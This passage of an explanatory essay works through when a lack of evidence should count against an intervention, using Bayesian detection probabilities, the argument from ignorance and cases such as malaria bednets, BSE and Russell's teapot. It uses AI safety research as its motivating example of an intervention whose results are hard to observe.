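# When lack of evidence counts against acting: reasoning where feedback is sparse

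## What "no evidence" can mean

An intervention is anything people do to change an outcome, such as trying a drug, running a charity programme, passing a law or pursuing a research agenda. People often reject an intervention because "there is no evidence that it works". Doctors and statisticians have long argued over how good a reason that is. The same argument now comes up in debates about work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where results are unusually hard to see.

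A health ministry that hands out insecticide-treated bednets can count malaria cases afterwards. After Malawi distributed nets nationwide in 2024 and 2025, its malaria programme recorded about 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from about 2.4 million in the same months of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018), a Cochrane review of trials comparing people with nets to people without them, reports that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, saving between five and six lives a year for every thousand children who have them.

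No such count exists for research meant to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, treats the loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If a research programme lowered the monthly hazard to 0.008, the chance for the year would fall to about 9%, but the year would probably look the same with or without the research. According to the paper, nobody has measured the effect of safety research on this hazard. Nor can anyone run a controlled experiment with human extinction as the endpoint, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

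A critic can fairly say that no count of averted catastrophes supports the research. A critic could have made a similar complaint about treated nets before 1987, the date of the earliest trial in the Cochrane review, though the nets would presumably have protected children just as well then.

### Five situations behind one phrase

Balan (2008), in *Doctor, There are Two Kinds of “No Evidence”*, describes going with a relative to see an oncologist. The relative's scans had been clean for some time, and Balan expected to discuss how to weigh more chemotherapy against its side effects, but the oncologist said there was "no evidence" that more chemotherapy did any good once the signs of disease had gone. Balan asked whether he meant that many studies had looked for a benefit and failed to find one, or that hardly anyone had studied the question. By Balan's account, the oncologist did not seem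 to see the difference. Many studies that found no benefit would have made the case for stopping overwhelming, but with few or no studies, the decision would have rested on theory and imperfect observation.

Balan charitably suggests that the oncologist may have known that doctors who interpret weak evidence for themselves tend to overtreat, and therefore decided to do nothing without strong evidence. That policy would be defensible, but it concerns how to act, and the patient had asked about the drug.

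Two kinds turn out to be too few. The phrase covers at least five situations.

"No evidence" sometimes means that nobody has studied the question. *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (Braithwaite, 2013), an essay on evidence-based medicine, gives the example that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths. This is correct if "evidence" means a formal test in an adequately large study, but it doesn't help a pedestrian decide whether to look.

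Sometimes "no evidence" means that somebody has looked, but with a test too weak to find the effect. A parent who listens at the bedroom door for two seconds and hears nothing has no evidence that the baby is awake. A BMJ blog gives a medical example in which one treatment cures half of all patients, its rival cures none, and a trial gives each treatment to four patients. Two recover on the first treatment and none on the second. If both treatments were useless and two of the eight patients were going to recover anyway, both would be in the first group about one time in five. By the usual standards, the trial has found no difference, and a newspaper might report "no evidence that the treatment works" even though it cures half the people who take it.

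A mechanic who takes the brakes apart and finds nothing wrong also has no evidence of a fault, but the driver can relax because the mechanic looked carefully where a fault would have shown. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a short post on the phrase, illustrates the distinction with Bigfoot. Explorers who searched for Bigfoot and didn't find it have learned something about whether it exists, while people who never searched have not.

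"No evidence" can also mean that evidence exists but the speaker does not count it. A cook who has made the same bread every week for ten years knows a good deal about what happens when she leaves out the salt, though she has published nothing. In medicine, a hunch or an anecdote often does not count as evidence, so a doctor can say "no evidence" about something every colleague on the ward has seen.

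Finally, "no evidence" can mean that the evidence points the other way. There is no evidence that smoking is good for the lungs, but saying only that leaves out that doctors know smoking damages them.

Newspaper readers usually cannot tell which of these the writer means by "no evidence". Scott Alexander made this complaint in *The Phrase “No Evidence” Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* (2021), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Early in the COVID pandemic, the public read that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, and no evidence linking the disease to indoor dining. Both the transmission and the link were plausible but nobody had checked them properly yet, and both turned out to be real. The public later read that there was no evidence that 45,000 people had died of vaccine complications, but this time the scientists meant that the claim was false. Readers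 who had learned from the earlier headlines that a claim with "no evidence" could be true would not have been much reassured.

Alexander thinks the problem goes deeper than wording, and he tests this with four cases. A joking paper in the BMJ found no study showing that parachutes prevent injury, so it seems that informal evidence should count. But hundreds of people say that aliens have abducted them, and most of us don't want to count that informal evidence. By Alexander's count, at least ninety peer-reviewed studies support homeopathy, but he dismisses them because homeopathy has no way to work, given what is known of chemistry and the body. And no study or eyewitness report addresses whether Henry VIII had a spleen, but he obviously did. Alexander challenges anyone to define "no evidence" in a way that doesn't mislead in any of these cases.

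This is a good challenge, but the spleen case also shows where to look for an answer. No one has observed Henry's own abdomen, but anatomists have seen a great many others, which is why nobody hesitates.

Both writers suggest replacements for "no evidence". Alexander would have journalists write "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated a claim, and otherwise say plainly that scientists think it is false. Braithwaite wants doctors to choose between four statements: that the science is inconclusive and they do not know what is best; that it is inconclusive but their experience favours one option; that studies have shown no benefit; or that it is a close call and the best choice depends on the patient. His list is meant for conversations with patients, and it does not separate untested treatments from badly tested ones. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for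 a study, because a bad test may lead people to think the question is settled.

### Evidence, priors and likelihood ratios

A more useful definition counts an observation as evidence, wherever it was published, if it is more probable when a claim is true than when it is false, or less probable. *Absence of Evidence* adopts this definition, which is standard in Bayesian probability, the branch of probability theory concerned with how beliefs should change. By this definition, what everyone knows about falling from a height is evidence that parachutes work. An alien abduction story is also evidence, but it is weak because people would tell such stories even if there were no aliens.

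The prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking an observation into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a friend with a headache takes an unfamiliar tablet, and your prior probability that tablets of this sort work is 50%. An hour later the headache has gone. If the tablet works, a headache goes within the hour 80% of the time. If it doesn't, 40% of headaches go in that time anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80 divided by 40, or 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. You can check this by imagining 100 such cases. The tablet works in 50 of them, and 40 of those headaches go within the hour. It doesn't work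 in the other 50, but 20 of those headaches go too. So the tablet works in 40 of the 60 cases where the headache goes.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged. Ratios above 1 raise it, ratios below 1 lower it, and ratios further from 1 change it more.

A "no evidence" headline may reflect only a small shift on this scale. The day after Alexander's essay appeared, the *Financial Times* ran a "no evidence" story about whether a new COVID variant was less lethal, because one study had failed to find a difference. In his *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander looked up how forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had responded to the same study. They had lowered their probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to 63%. If the study explains the whole drop, they treated its result as about two-thirds as likely if the variant was milder as if it was not, which makes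 the result weak evidence against a milder variant. The forecast later rose to 80%.

The five situations differ in these terms. When nobody has looked, the lack of findings usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a weak test that finds nothing has a ratio only slightly lower. A thorough search that finds nothing can have a ratio far below 1, and so can evidence against the claim. When the speaker has left out some evidence, the ratio depends on that evidence, so the listener has to find out what it was. In the case of Henry's spleen, the conclusion rests entirely on the prior.

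### What makes a feedback loop

Evidence about an intervention often comes from carrying it out. A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, observing the result and correcting the next action. People learn from such a loop when they can observe the result, the result arrives promptly, they can attribute it to what they did, and they repeat the cycle often enough to tell a pattern from luck.

Buying things for oneself has all four. In his talk *Why Global Poverty?*, Kaufman (2015) notes that a shopper who gets a bad product can complain, go elsewhere or leave a poor review. (*Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022) calls part of the talk's discussion of existential risk mostly wrong, but the shop example does not depend on it.) Buying for somebody else is harder. If a gift never arrives, the recipient may not know that one was sent, and the giver goes on believing that it helped, which is the default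 situation in charity.

A field can lack one feature and have the rest. If a forester plants half a wood with one variety of oak and half with another, she will be able to see the result across thousands of trees and trace it to her choice, but only after decades. Engineers who try to land a probe on Mars learn within minutes whether it survived, and if it didn't, the data it sent during the descent may well show them why, but years can pass before they try again.

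Malaria control, which looked enviable at the start, is weakest on attribution. Burkina Faso's cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Health workers were using nets, vaccines, indoor spraying and treatment of mosquito breeding sites at the same time, so the national total doesn't show how much each measure contributed. In Malawi, the malaria programme's manager linked the fall to nets and awareness campaigns, but nobody had tested the link. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) says that rising living standards and the growth of cities have probably lowered malaria as well. Randomized trials do show the effect of nets, because chance decided who got one.

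However, the trials in the Cochrane review took place between 1987 and 2001, and mosquitoes in 48 countries now have confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the insecticides used on nets. Pryce and colleagues judged in 2018 that the evidence on resistance was not strong enough to downgrade the old results. But WHO says in *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) that resistance is making nets less effective. The same release reports that cuts in foreign aid forced countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, so a field can lose its feedback while its work continues.

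For the outcome that AI safety researchers care most about, all four features are missing or nearly so. Nobody can observe that a catastrophe has become less likely. If one did happen, it would be too late to correct anything, and there may be no second chance. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, concedes that it could be hard to know whether the field has succeeded in reducing the risk. Smaller questions, such as how quickly a developer notices that a system is behaving dangerously, are easier to answer.

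Some evidence about AI is missing simply because people have not looked for it yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI harms work, and explains that many are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. More studies could fill at least part of that gap, but they could not count averted extinctions.

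Someone who says there is no evidence that AI safety research works may therefore be right and still tell us very little. Three questions remain. When does missing evidence count against an intervention, and how much? Why don't simple rules, such as acting only on what trials have shown, settle the matter? And how is the case for acting at all affected if feedback on the outcome that matters will come late or never?

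## When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Missing evidence counts against an intervention if that evidence would have been more likely to turn up had the intervention worked than had it not. The bigger the difference, the more the absence counts. This follows from ordinary probability, but it contradicts the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, applying the slogan to weapons of mass destruction in Iraq in 2002. The astronomer Carl Sagan applied it to intelligent life on other planets.

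People ignore the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when they reason about ordinary things. Stephens points out that a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has been there lately. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes notices that a dog did not bark and concludes that the culprit was someone the dog knew.

### Why finding nothing must count

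Suppose a gardener hears that crushed eggshells keep slugs off lettuces. Let H be the claim that they do, and let E be the observation that her lettuces have fewer holes a week after she puts the shells down. Before she looks, her prior is P(H). If she finds fewer holes, her posterior will be P(H|E), the probability of H given E. If she doesn't, it will be P(H|¬E), where ¬E means that E did not happen.

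The eggshells can work and she finds fewer holes, or they can work and she doesn't. The prior is the sum of these two possibilities:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

The probability that H and E are both true equals the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E. The same goes for ¬E, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(¬E) × P(H|¬E)

P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the two posteriors, and an average must lie between the numbers that go into it. If finding fewer holes would raise the gardener's probability above the prior, failing to find fewer must lower it below the prior, unless she was certain beforehand what she would see. Similarly, if the average height in a school class is 150 cm and the girls average more than that, the boys must average less.

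Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives the argument in this form in an essay on Read the Sequences. When an economist quoted it approvingly on the blog Econlib (2007), one reader replied that the mathematics was garbage. The reader had left out the weights and thought that the two posteriors had to add up to the prior, which would require one of them to be negative. The reader withdrew the objection thirteen minutes later.

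So the gardener cannot decide in advance to count a good week for the lettuces as evidence for eggshells but ignore a bad week. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) uses the term "risk principle" for the principle that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it. A charity that would advertise a good evaluation should become at least slightly less confident if the evaluation finds nothing.

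### How far the probability falls

The drop may be very small. Its size depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that supporting evidence would have appeared by now if the claim were true, and the false-alarm probability, which is the chance that apparently supporting evidence would have appeared by now if the claim were false.

Imagine that the gardener owns a book of 200 slug remedies, of which 100 work, so her prior for each remedy is 0.5. She tries them all. She has an 80% chance of noticing an improvement when a remedy works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, for example because a dry week kept the slugs away. She therefore notices an improvement with 80 of the remedies that work and 5 of those that don't. She notices nothing with the other 115, of which 20 work. Noticing nothing therefore lowers the probability that a remedy works from 0.5 to 20/115, or about 0.17.

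Suppose she inspects the lettuces at dusk without her glasses, and her detection probability is only 0.1. She notices nothing with 90 of the remedies that work and 95 of those that don't, so the probability that a remedy works, given that she notices nothing, is 90/185, or about 0.49. If her detection probability is 0.05, the same as her false-alarm probability, she notices nothing with 95 of each kind, and the probability stays at 0.5.

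For a prior p, a detection probability d and a false-alarm probability f, the general formula is

P(H|¬E) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is (1 − d)/(1 − f). With a prior of 0.5 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Probability after finding nothing | Probability after finding something |
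|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two people with the same prior can look at the same empty result and reasonably end up at 17% and 49%, because they disagree about whether the evidence would have shown up. Arguments about "no evidence" are often disagreements about this detection probability, and it would be better to debate it directly.

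False alarms matter too, though usually less. If half of the useless remedies seemed to help, finding no benefit in a test with a detection probability of 0.8 would lower the probability that a remedy works to 0.29 instead of 0.17.

Some evidence is rare but almost impossible to get by mistake. Suppose a walker spends an afternoon looking for otters on a river and starts with a probability of 0.5 that otters visit it. If they do, she has a 0.1 chance of photographing one, and if they don't, she has a 0.001 chance of mistaking another animal for one. A find raises her probability to 0.99, while finding nothing lowers it only to 0.47. Her prior must equal the average of these two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome. She will find nothing on about 95% of such afternoons, so her posterior after finding nothing has to stay close to her prior.

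A reader of the Econlib post brought up the coelacanth, a fish that biologists believed had died out with the dinosaurs because nobody had found a more recent fossil. Then a fishing crew caught one off South Africa in 1938. The reader concluded that missing evidence counts only when the thing you are looking for is likely to produce evidence. Strictly, it counts a little even when that is unlikely, but the biologists gave it too much weight.

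Weak evidence can add up. If the gardener's dusk inspections were independent of each other, ten that found nothing would lower the probability that a remedy works from 50% to about 37%, and fifty would lower it to about 6%. But they may not be independent. If nobody could see the improvement at dusk, fifty inspections would provide no more evidence than one.

### What Stephens's proof assumes

Stephens reaches the same result by comparing likelihoods. If bear tracks are more probable when a bear has visited than when it hasn't, then clean snow must be more probable when no bear has visited, because the probabilities of tracks and no tracks add up to 1 in each case. Finding clean snow therefore lowers the probability that a bear has visited.

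The proof rests on three assumptions. One is that you are uncertain about the claim, since someone already sure about the bear will not change their mind on seeing clean snow. Another, which Stephens calls "genuine evidence" and considers the most important, is that the evidence you are looking for is more probable if the claim is true. If tracks were less likely when a bear had visited, clean snow would be a reason to stay indoors.

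The last assumption is that you take account of everything you know. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will be clean whether or not a bear has come by, so clean snow is no longer evidence that none has. Similarly, a lack of bad restaurant reviews is usually a good sign, but not if you know that the owner deletes them.

As with Bigfoot, the result holds only if somebody looked. Stephens says that people who never checked a drug for harmful side effects have not gained even slight evidence that it is free of them. He thinks the slogan is true of such cases. It is also true as a point of logic, because you cannot deduce that a claim is false just because nobody has proved it. Stephens suspects that the slogan is popular largely because people have this logical point in mind, or are thinking of badly designed studies that find no difference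 between a drug and a placebo.

He is careful to conclude only that an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a claim, not by how much. His argument also doesn't settle what to believe overall, since there may be plenty of other evidence for or against the claim.

### Missing fossils

The philosopher Elliott Sober applied this kind of analysis to evolution. If two living species share an ancestor, there should once have been creatures intermediate in form between them, and an expedition may find fossils of them. Creationists treat the failure to find such fossils as evidence against common ancestry. Sober argues, in Strevens's account, that it is evidence against common ancestry, but very weak evidence.

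Sober relies on the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. To use made-up numbers, suppose that intermediates certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't, and that the expedition has a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate if any existed. The chance of a find is then 1% under common ancestry and 0.1% under separate ancestry, a likelihood ratio of 10. The chance of no find is 99% under common ancestry and 99.9% under separate ancestry, a ratio of 0.991. Starting from even odds, a find would raise the probability of common ancestry to 91%, and an empty dig would lower it to 49.8%.

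Sober concludes that the slogan is false if taken literally. Read charitably, it means that missing evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record as an example, and says it is futile to make much of the gaps when palaeontologists have already found so many fossils that support evolution.

Some people who believe in common ancestry do not accept Sober's defence of it. Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, argues that Sober does not answer the most serious challenge from the fossil record, and that his general method for comparing the strength of finds and gaps as evidence is flawed. A gap that persists through hundreds of digs would certainly count for more than a gap after one. How much more depends on whether the digs are independent, and they would not be if the intermediates had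 soft bodies that rarely fossilised.

Strevens has a different complaint, which is that Sober's reading makes the slogan mean nearly the opposite of what it says, even though statisticians print it on T-shirts. He suggests it means that missing evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means, roughly, evidence whose strength scientists can agree on.

Suppose one scientist thinks the made-up expedition had a 1% chance of finding a fossil if intermediates existed, and another thinks it had a 90% chance. They will agree about what a find would mean, because 90% against 9% is the same ratio of 10 as 1% against 0.1%. The chance of fossilization and discovery cancels out, as long as an intermediate of a given form was equally likely to leave a fossil whichever hypothesis is true. But they will disagree about an empty dig. The ratio is 99% against 99.9%, or 0.991,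 for the pessimist, and 10% against 91%, or 0.11, for the optimist.

The two scientists also cannot easily settle who is right, because the answer depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how mud covered their bones and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Both accept that the empty dig counts against common ancestry to some degree. Strevens argues that agreeing on which way the evidence points is worthless without agreeing on how strongly, because scientists cannot tell whether the intermediates never existed or nobody has looked hard enough.

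Strevens admits that this has an awkward consequence. However long people searched in vain for something, they would never have scientific evidence that it didn't exist unless they had looked everywhere. He says he is interpreting the T-shirt, not defending it, and that the doctrine may go a little too far.

People who disagree about how likely a search was to succeed can often agree on a minimum. If everyone accepts that a search had at least an even chance of finding its target if the target existed, and that a false find was almost impossible, then everyone should accept that finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of about a half or less for the target's existence. Someone whose prior was 50% should end up no higher than about 33%.

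People can sometimes measure the detection probability as well. A publisher who wants to know how far to trust a proofreader's clean report can plant twenty spelling mistakes in a manuscript and count how many she catches. If she catches eighteen, and the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones, a clean report from her is strong evidence that a page has no spelling mistakes.

Where people can't agree on a limit or run a test like this, Strevens's point still applies. A critic who says that the lack of evidence should count heavily against an intervention relies on an estimate of how likely the evidence was to appear. People who estimate this differently have no reason to be persuaded until the critic defends the estimate.

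### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed inference from missing evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which goes back to John Locke. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) give a typical example: ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. This is clearly a bad argument, but they also give an example of the kind of argument scientists routinely make, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects.

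Philosophers who study argument disagree about whether arguments from ignorance can be reasonable. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) compares Douglas Walton, who holds that some are, with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who hold that all of them are fallacious. Walton's test, as Stephens explains it, is whether you would have had evidence for the claim if it were true. If you would have, and you have none, you can conclude that the claim is false. The test works well when you can answer it with a plain yes or no, but the answer is usually "probably" or "perhaps".

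*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) therefore treats these arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion more or less probable without guaranteeing it, and calls the textbook examples "not unsound but simply weak". *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) traces the weakness of the ghost argument to its content. Ghost hunters have no instrument that would reliably detect a ghost, so the lack of a disproof is about as probable whether or not ghosts exist. The prior probability of ghosts is also low. The drug argument has the same form, but if thousands of patients have taken the drug while doctors watched for side effects, a common one would very likely have shown up.

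Some philosophers reply that the ghost argument is a fallacy because the speaker shifts the burden of proof, demanding a disproof when he owes the listener a reason to believe in ghosts. Hahn and colleagues answer that anyone who makes this accusation has already decided that the speaker's reason is bad, and still needs to explain why. If the lack of a disproof were a good reason to believe in ghosts, the speaker would have met the burden by mentioning it.

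Arguments from missing evidence are often weaker than arguments from positive evidence, but not always. Hahn and colleagues show that if the prior is 50% and the test is better than chance, a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one when false alarms are rarer than misses. The gardener with good eyesight misses 20% of the remedies that work and has false alarms with 5% of those that don't. When she sees an improvement, there is a 94% chance that the remedy works, but when she sees nothing, there is only an 83% chance that it doesn't. If she missed 5% and had false alarms with 20%, the two percentages would swap. Oaksford and Hahn say that false alarms are rarer than misses in many clinical and psychological tests. Smoke alarms tend to be the other way round. They go off when somebody makes toast but rarely stay silent in a fire, so silence from a working alarm is stronger evidence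 that there is no fire than noise is that there is one.

### How people judge missing evidence

Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people find arguments convincing when they should on the Bayesian account. In their 2004 experiment, participants read dialogues on two topics, including whether a drug had side effects. They found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and fifty tests more convincing than one. They also judged that a character who initially leaned towards the conclusion would end up more convinced of it. These results all fit the Bayesian account, but participants would have found it hard to ignore the difference between one test and fifty.

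Hahn and colleagues then ran a subtler experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, using dialogues they had written on four topics, including the privatization of public transport and the dangers of cloning. In one dialogue, Brenda tries to persuade Adam that privatization is beneficial, or, in another version, that it is not. Her source is either a non-governmental research body or a television interview with passers-by, and Adam begins either "fairly convinced" of the claim or only half believing it. Participants rated how convinced Adam should be at the end, from 0 to 10.

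The source's reliability made by far the largest difference, with ratings averaging 5.58 for the more reliable sources and 3.21 for the less reliable ones. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. A stronger initial belief raised the average from 4.32 to 4.47. All three differences were statistically significant, but the last two were small. In the negative version, a source seems to have said that privatization was not beneficial, which is closer to testimony than to a search that found nothing.

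The second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, tested arguments closer to the ghost argument, which infers that something exists from a lack of evidence *against* it. A defender of the textbooks might say that this is the true fallacy. Hahn and colleagues used arguments about a library book, a train stop, a hospital procedure and a secret treaty. One version of the book argument concluded that the book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing. Another concluded that the book was not on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as there. Two further versions used what the catalogue did state. Each participant saw one version for each topic.

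Arguments from what a record left out were always rated less convincing than a plain positive statement. The ghost-like version averaged 3.36 out of 10 across the topics. This was significantly above zero, but that means little because ratings could not go below zero. For the library book, the ghost-like argument averaged 6.16 and the ordinary negative argument only 4.0, so the form that textbooks condemn can be the more convincing of the two. The ghost-like argument did worse than the ordinary one for two other topics, and there was no significant difference for the treaty. Hahn and colleagues attribute the variation to how complete people think each record is, a property known as epistemic closure.

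In these experiments people judged arguments that somebody else had put into words, but outside the laboratory they often have to notice for themselves that something is missing. Hsu (2017), in *When something is missing*, imagines a pub where people drink both dark and light beer, and asks how easily you would notice that one customer only ever drank light. The missing dark beers are informative only if you would have expected some. If customers normally choose dark beer half the time, the chance that this man would drink five light beers in a row by luck is about 3%. But if customers choose dark beer only one time in twenty, the chance is about 77%, and five light beers tell you almost nothing about him.

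An event that has not happened may be possible but not have occurred yet, or it may never occur. In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater tested whether people draw this distinction. In two experiments, they varied how strongly participants should have expected an event to be absent, and asked them whether the data showed a pattern. Participants could tell coincidence from a real pattern, and their judgements agreed with a simple Bayesian model. Together with the Cardiff results, this suggests that people reason fairly well about missing evidence when they can see how likely the evidence was.

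People often can't tell whether they would have noticed the evidence if it had been there. In *Inference About Absence*, a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit famous for its smell, concludes that the shop has none. Her inference is sound only if she knows that she would smell durians if they were there and not otherwise. With a heavy cold, she might not realise how little she could smell. People may also have a more general bias. Cherubini (2013) discusses the conjecture that they overrate clues that are present compared with clues that are absent, because in ordinary life a given feature is usually absent and its presence is therefore more informative. Someone with this bias would overlook absences that matter.

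### When finding nothing changes nothing

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for even the most powerful telescopes to show. Astronomers who look for the teapot will see nothing whether or not it exists. The detection probability and the false-alarm probability are both practically zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however many times they look with the same telescopes.

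Still, hardly anyone believes in the teapot, and they are right not to. Teapots come from potteries, getting one into orbit around the sun would take a rocket, and nobody has any reason to think that anyone has sent one. The probability was tiny before anybody looked, and it remains tiny. Astronomers' failure to see the teapot cannot be the reason for disbelieving in it.

Russell used the teapot to argue that sceptics do not have to disprove what believers assert. Critics sometimes apply this argument to an intervention whose benefits nobody could have observed yet. They are right that its supporters should give some reason to think it works. But the missing evidence does not change the prior probability that it works, and critics who compare it to the teapot still have to show that this probability is nearly as low as the teapot's.

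## Whether anyone would have looked and reported

Suppose you hear that hens lay more eggs if the farmer plays them music, and you have never come across any evidence for this. If the claim were true, evidence would have reached you only if somebody had looked into it, noticed the extra eggs, and published the result where you would see it. The detection probability is therefore a product of three chances, each worked out on the assumption that the claim is true:

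d = P(someone looked) × P(they found it, if they looked) × P(they told us, if they found it)

If you put these at 30%, 70% and 50%, the detection probability is about 10%. Assuming that nobody would report the effect by mistake, hearing nothing should then lower a prior of 50% only to about 47%. If each chance were 90%, the detection probability would be about 73%, and hearing nothing should lower the same prior to about 21%. If any one of the three chances is close to zero, the detection probability is too, however high the other two are.

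People often skip this calculation. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg once told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now if it were true. Goldberg points out in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* that the same reasoning works well for a sports fan who worries that her team has traded its star player, because reporters follow the team closely and would publish the news at once. The friend misjudged the last of the three chances. Economists had also looked at world poverty and found the fall, but it had received relatively little coverage.

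### Complete records and thorough searches

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* defines epistemic closure as the condition that, if a claim were true, people would already know it. An argument like the friend's is sound if it meets this condition. Louise Cummings, who studies reasoning in public health, divides the condition in two. The body of knowledge on the question must be complete, and somebody must have searched it extensively. She calls only the first of these "closure".

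Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, imagines looking up the train from Belfast to Dublin for a friend who wants to get off at Newry. The timetable lists stops at Dundalk and Drogheda but not Newry. Timetables list every stop, and she has read the whole entry, so she can tell her friend that the train does not stop at Newry. She could not say so if someone had torn off half the page, or if she had only glanced at it.

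British officials relied on a much less complete record when they reassured the public about BSE, or "mad cow disease". This fatal brain disease appeared in British cattle in November 1986, and for years officials repeated that there was no evidence it could infect humans. In January 1994 the chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, accepts that such statements were correct in the early years. But diseases of this family can take decades to produce symptoms, and scientists could not ethically try to infect people. Anyone who had caught the disease from beef in the late 1980s would probably still have seemed healthy.

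Suppose that, if BSE could infect people, there was a 2% chance that doctors would have recognised a human case by 1990. Finding no cases by then should have lowered a 50% prior that BSE could infect people to 49.5%. In March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of several cases of a new variant of CJD in young people. The variant had killed 178 people in the UK by 2021 (Cummings, 2024, *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks*).

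Scientists had used the same words about scrapie, a related disease of sheep, with much better reason. Scrapie had been common in British sheep for about 250 years. In 1987 Brown and colleagues completed a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world literature, and found no sign that scrapie had ever infected anyone. Cummings judges that they met both conditions and could conclude that scrapie does not infect people.

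Officials then reasoned that BSE was like scrapie and so would not infect people either, but later laboratory work showed that the two diseases were distinct. Cummings thinks scientists should have seen a warning in the scrapie record earlier. If people had eaten infected sheep for centuries without harm, scrapie did not spread easily through food, which cast doubt on the theory that cattle had caught it from their feed. This argument is less convincing than her main point, because a disease could spread through food to cattle and not to people.

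Cummings also sees some benefit in investigators treating the question of human infection as closed, since they could then work on questions they had a chance of answering. But they could have set the question aside without telling anyone the answer was no.

In November 1989, without waiting for evidence, the government banned from human food the cattle organs it thought most likely to carry the disease. The public inquiry into BSE later praised the ban, but complained that officials had played down its importance when presenting it. It can make sense to guard against a danger that you think unlikely. Hinton (2018) makes a similar point in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, discussing Douglas Walton's example of someone at a firing range who does not know whether a gun is loaded. Walton says that this person should infer that it is. Hinton replies that they should infer only that it *might* be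 loaded, and handle it accordingly. A loaded gun looks the same as an unloaded one from a distance, so not knowing is no evidence either way.

Cummings has also tested whether the public notices when a record is incomplete. She gave 879 adults eight short passages, each ending in a "no evidence" statement about a health risk, and asked whether the risk was real. Half the passages described real cases, including BSE and scrapie, and half described invented ones. The table shows the share who accepted the conclusion each statement suggested.

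| | Exhaustive search | Limited search |
|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge | 68.4% | 33% |
| Incomplete knowledge | 16.6% | 10.3% |

People were most willing to rely on missing evidence when both conditions held, and least willing when neither did. Some explained why, including one man who compared BSE to asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure to asbestos. However, each passage had a different topic, which may account for part of the pattern. For example, the passage on genetically modified food described complete knowledge and a limited search, but only 17.6% accepted its conclusion, about half the average for that combination.

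### What a referee leaves out

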